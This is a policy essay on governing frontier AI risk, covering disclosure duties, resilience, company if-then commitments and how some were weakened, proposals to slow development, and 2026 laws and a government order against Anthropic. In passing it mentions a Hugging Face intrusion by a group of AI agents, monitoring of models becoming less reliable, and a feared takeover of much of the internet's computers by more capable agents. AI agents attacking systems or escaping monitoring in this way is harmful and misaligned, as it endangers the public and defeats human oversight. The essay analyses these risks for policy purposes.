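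Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to produce the same information as mandatory disclosure. Lawyers commonly warn companies against writing about dangers, because an engineer's worried email may help the other side in a lawsuit. A company that documents a fault can therefore be worse off than one that never looked for it. A legal duty to assess and record risks removes the advantage of not looking.

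The usual objection is that such duties burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock cite a federal reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. It would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The companies that commented suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea.

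*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends several of the same measures. It treats modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave as possible evidence, so a legislature would not have to wait for observed harm. It also recommends a system for reporting harmful events after release, as exists for medicines. Existing agencies might be able to deal with some of the problems reported this way without new powers over AI.

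Reporting can become a substitute for action, though. Casper and colleagues fear that people will use vague calls for research to stall regulation. But none of their 15 measures would, by itself, stop a developer from releasing a system it had reported to be dangerous. They leave that decision to legislators and expect the evidence to persuade them. Asbestos is a discouraging precedent, since most of the avoidable deaths in the Dutch estimate came from delay after the experts had agreed. Evidence rules would be more useful if the law also named an official who has to read the reports and respond when one describes a danger.

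### Resilience

Resilience is society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. Narayanan and Kapoor made it one of their main defences against AI risk in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They returned to it in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI was dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" government action.

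They accept that attackers can use a new capability at once, so their case does not depend on AI spreading slowly. They expect defenders to get the same capability and often make better use of it. For years, software that automatically searches other software for flaws has worked on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download it. It has become a core defensive tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. They admit that earlier transitions were rough and that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites.

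They worry most about hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing there and to reward people who report flaws. They also propose better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. Screening works just as well if the customer never used AI, so the money is not wasted if fears about AI prove exaggerated.

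Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with extraordinary intervention, which they recognise by three marks:

1. It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate but have not observed.
2. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

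They demand stronger justification for measures that have more of these features. They doubt that restrictions on AI models can meet this standard, because rivals catch up with the best models within months. A restriction achieves very little if nobody improves hospital security in that time.

This is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone, but resilience has limits too. Kapoor and Narayanan see an advantage in resilience imposing no costs on AI companies, but the people paying instead would often be hospitals or taxpayers who had no part in creating the risk. Resilience also takes years to build. It helps most with harms that happen repeatedly and leave time to recover, and much less with a single catastrophe.

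They say governments have neglected it because securing thousands of hospitals requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one signature. The AI companies have also started to ask for this work. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, describes a brief "defender's window" before the ability to attack becomes widely available, and calls for governments to invest in defence and set security requirements for developers.

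### Triggers and their record

A trigger, or if-then commitment, is a measure set in advance that takes effect when a stated sign appears. Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to delay release until it had made sure that customers could not easily get such help from the model. People who disagree about whether a model will ever have that ability can still agree on what should happen if it does. Triggers also save time when the sign appears, because people have already debated what to do.

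Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones. The table shows what became of some important commitments at two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The details on Anthropic come from its own account (Anthropic, 2026) and from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). Those on OpenAI come from *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) and *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026).

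| Company | Commitment | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stronger safeguards once a model might help with chemical or biological weapons | Switched on in May 2025 | Kept |
| Anthropic | A written case that risks are acceptable once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Replaced in February 2026 by a much higher threshold, with no promise of such a case | Moved |
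| Anthropic | Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its most capable future models | Became a recommendation to the whole industry in February 2026 | Weakened |
| Anthropic | A pause if safeguards are not ready in time | Removed in February 2026 | Dropped |
| OpenAI | No release of a model above "medium" risk | Replaced in April 2025 by a rule allowing release with sufficient safeguards | Moved |
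| OpenAI | Treating mass manipulation as a possible critical risk | Removed in April 2025 | Dropped |
| OpenAI | Safeguards during development if a model may have critical capabilities | Slowed its Astra model in August 2026 | Kept, at least at first |

Seven commitments from two companies are too few to yield a general rate, but these companies kept the commitments that were practical to keep even if other companies did not follow. Anthropic found its safeguards against biological misuse feasible at reasonable cost. OpenAI was cautious in slowing Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, rather than waiting for proof of them. But it did so weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, when the whole industry was watching, and the delay was short. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie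 promises it's being responsible*.

The commitments that AI companies gave up could have made them fall behind competitors. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had abandoned its commitment to pause because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. OpenAI made a similar exception in 2025, saying it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025).

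Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They point out that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without them. They would rather a company admit what it won't do than leave in place a commitment it wouldn't honour. That is reasonable, but it also means outsiders should not have counted on the pause in the first place. Karnofsky himself led the revision after he joined Anthropic.

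Companies also have a reason not to notice that they have reached a threshold. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached one could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, and the company now concedes that this discouraged it from doing so. This incentive can matter even if no one cheats, because the evidence can be unclear. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. When the evidence is this unclear, whoever interprets it has a great deal of power, and that person should not work for the company.

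A trigger can come too late even if the company applies it honestly. If safeguards take two years to prepare, a company that starts work when its model reaches the dangerous level will have a dangerous model without safeguards for two years. It needs a trigger for preparation set well below the level at which harm becomes possible. Anthropic used to specify safeguards for two levels beyond its current models, but now does so for only one because it considers detailed plans for later levels too rigid.

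In the latest company proposal, from late 2026, OpenAI suggested shared thresholds that no developer would pass without showing that its safeguards worked (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Common rules would weaken the excuse that competitors are not stopping either. But OpenAI did not specify the threshold or how to pass the check, and these are the two things a developer could most easily set in its own favour.

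### Capacity before rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate well. They assume that AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what form the change will take. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that the institutions for it take years to build, so a government that starts when the need is obvious will start too late.

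They want agencies to collect information from developers, test models themselves, share what they learn with allies and protect whistleblowers. They also want the government to set voluntary security standards, because it knows more than any company about stopping foreign spies. Their highest priority is hiring. Private salaries can be many times higher than public ones, so they suggest a reserve corps of outside experts whom officials could call up in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and they consider even the British budget far too small.

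They also want rules that officials can update without a new law. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have revised the $100 million threshold fairly quickly, but California's legislature would have needed to pass another bill. Congress is even slower, and passed only 27 laws in 2023. The California report also recommends letting governments replace the measure itself, for instance by counting a model's users instead of its computing power.

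The weakest part of the proposal is the budget. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money", because even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the cost a thousand times over. The same reasoning would justify almost any project that might help, even projects that conflict with each other. Governments still have to compare competing uses of money and scarce experts. In the worked example, a preparatory step that cost 2 was worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of being too late by at least six percentage points. Most of Winter and Bullock's recommendations would probably pass such a test, because a few hundred good staff cost very little compared with the losses at stake.

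Critics may also worry that an agency with new tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this seriously and deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to punish a domestic company over a contract negotiation by using powers meant for foreign adversaries. Testing models and hiring engineers are much harder to abuse in this way.

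Being prepared makes a response faster, but someone still has to decide to respond. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Such a system would have helped in July only after someone gave the order, and in June the staff on duty saw an alert and let the evaluation continue.

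### Slower development

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and progress had been drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that the Hugging Face intrusion had shown what a large group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar motives could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said that laboratories might need to slow down because monitoring was becoming less reliable, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*.

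Amodei does not want to stop training new models. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some forms of this would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
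3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

He thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. Today's models can, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This is partly an argument for having waited, and it fits Ord's point about nearsightedness, that research becomes more useful when the danger is close enough to study. It also makes timing very important, because a slowdown helps only if it comes after there is something to study and before the systems are out of control.

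Slowing capability growth helps every other response. If capability doubled every 258 days instead of every 129, a government as slow as California's could wait to start responding until a problem reached about 1/7 of its critical size, instead of 1/43.

The most serious objection is that other countries would not slow down. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who had stressed the importance of winning the race. Some simple arithmetic supports the worry. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of their Chinese rivals and reduce their speed by half, while the rivals continue at full speed. The rivals draw level after a year, and by then the slowdown has delayed the most advanced AI by six months. If the Americans stop completely, the rivals draw level after six months, and the delay is again six months. However sharply one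 side slows, the delay it can buy before losing the lead is no longer than the lead itself. Amodei's extra year or two would therefore need either a longer lead or an agreement with China. (The delay could be longer if the rivals advance partly by copying, because slowing the leaders would then slow them too.)

An agreement to slow down looks difficult. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the American companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic". Leavy thinks a slowdown would benefit China, while China sees the proposal as directed against it, which leaves little trust to build on. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, thinks the debate was as much about this rivalry and the deadlock in Washington as about safety. American companies may not agree among themselves either. Sam Altman discussed a coordinated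 pause with OpenAI's staff in September, but The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported in October that the company was likely to find both the pacing and the agreement hard.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who is making the proposal. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he does not think the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown designed by the leading companies could easily protect them from newcomers. This is a good reason for governments to set the terms, as they partly would under Amodei's plan, but it does not show that the present speed is safe. The proposal is also more consistent with Anthropic's retreat in February than it may seem, because the company had said then that it would not stop alone, and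 it was now asking others to slow down with it.

### The law in December 2026

Most of the laws now in place gather evidence. Few of them would make a developer stop.

| Measure | Position | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Evidence |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Evidence |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Evidence, with powers to act on it |
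| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | The Commission moved in 2025 to postpone most duties | Substantive rules for particular uses |
| Britain | Testing first, legislation later | State capacity |
| US executive order of June 2026 | A voluntary framework | State capacity |

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the risk frameworks they publish and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Its whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, as Winter and Bullock point out. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. SB 53 thus makes company triggers more visible but does not set them. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements, and noted that some of its internal practices go beyond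 what the law requires (OpenAI 2026).

The RAISE Act is similar but requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours, rather than California's usual 15 days. OpenAI says it discovered the Hugging Face attack on 19 July, and it announced the attack on 21 July. If the laws covered such an incident, the report would have been due on 22 July under the RAISE Act and on 3 August under California's law, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement.

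The EU has gone furthest. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The EU's Code of Practice also asks developers for much more detailed reports than the American states do. Drafters added the rules for general-purpose models late, but the EU kept to its timetable for them. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were planned from the start and due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission moved to postpone them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

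Britain has concentrated on testing. Its government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had not published a bill by the end of 2025. Its AI Security Institute has produced some of the best public evidence on cheating and hacking by AI agents. But the institute depends on companies' cooperation, and a government that finds a dangerous model through voluntary testing may have no legal power to keep it off the market.

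The American executive order of June 2026 also relies on cooperation. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, it called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and said explicitly that it did not create a licensing requirement. Kapoor and Narayanan had considered a rumoured version of the order fairly mild, and thought early testing could give defenders time to prepare. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public cannot tell how well it works.

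### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access to them on 1 July. The Lawfare analysis describes the episode as a licensing system in practice, much as Ball did.

People who think governments can wait because they will act quickly in an emergency can fairly cite the order as an example of late action. It took effect almost immediately, whereas the EU needed 44 months from ChatGPT's release to enforce its rules. The order lasted 19 days and was easy to reverse.

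The order was also very blunt, because it cut off people who used the models to write software or study medicine along with anyone who might have misused them. It worked only because customers used the models through Anthropic and could not download them. By Kapoor and Narayanan's test, the order was as extraordinary as an intervention can be, since it anticipated harm, burdened a company and customers who had caused none, and bypassed Congress. It may still have been justified if the security fears were sound. But because nobody knew the requirements, other developers could learn little about how to avoid a similar order.

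Powers of this kind can also outlast the reason for them. When the main American export-control law lapsed in 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to keep the controls in force. Presidents relied on that emergency for 17 years, longer than most people would expect an emergency to last, until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. The controls themselves may have been sensible throughout.

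An expiry date would reduce this danger. For example, Congress could let officials suspend access to a model for 30 days but require them to publish their reasons and persuade a court before extending the suspension. The June order lasted 19 days, so a 30-day limit would not have shortened it.
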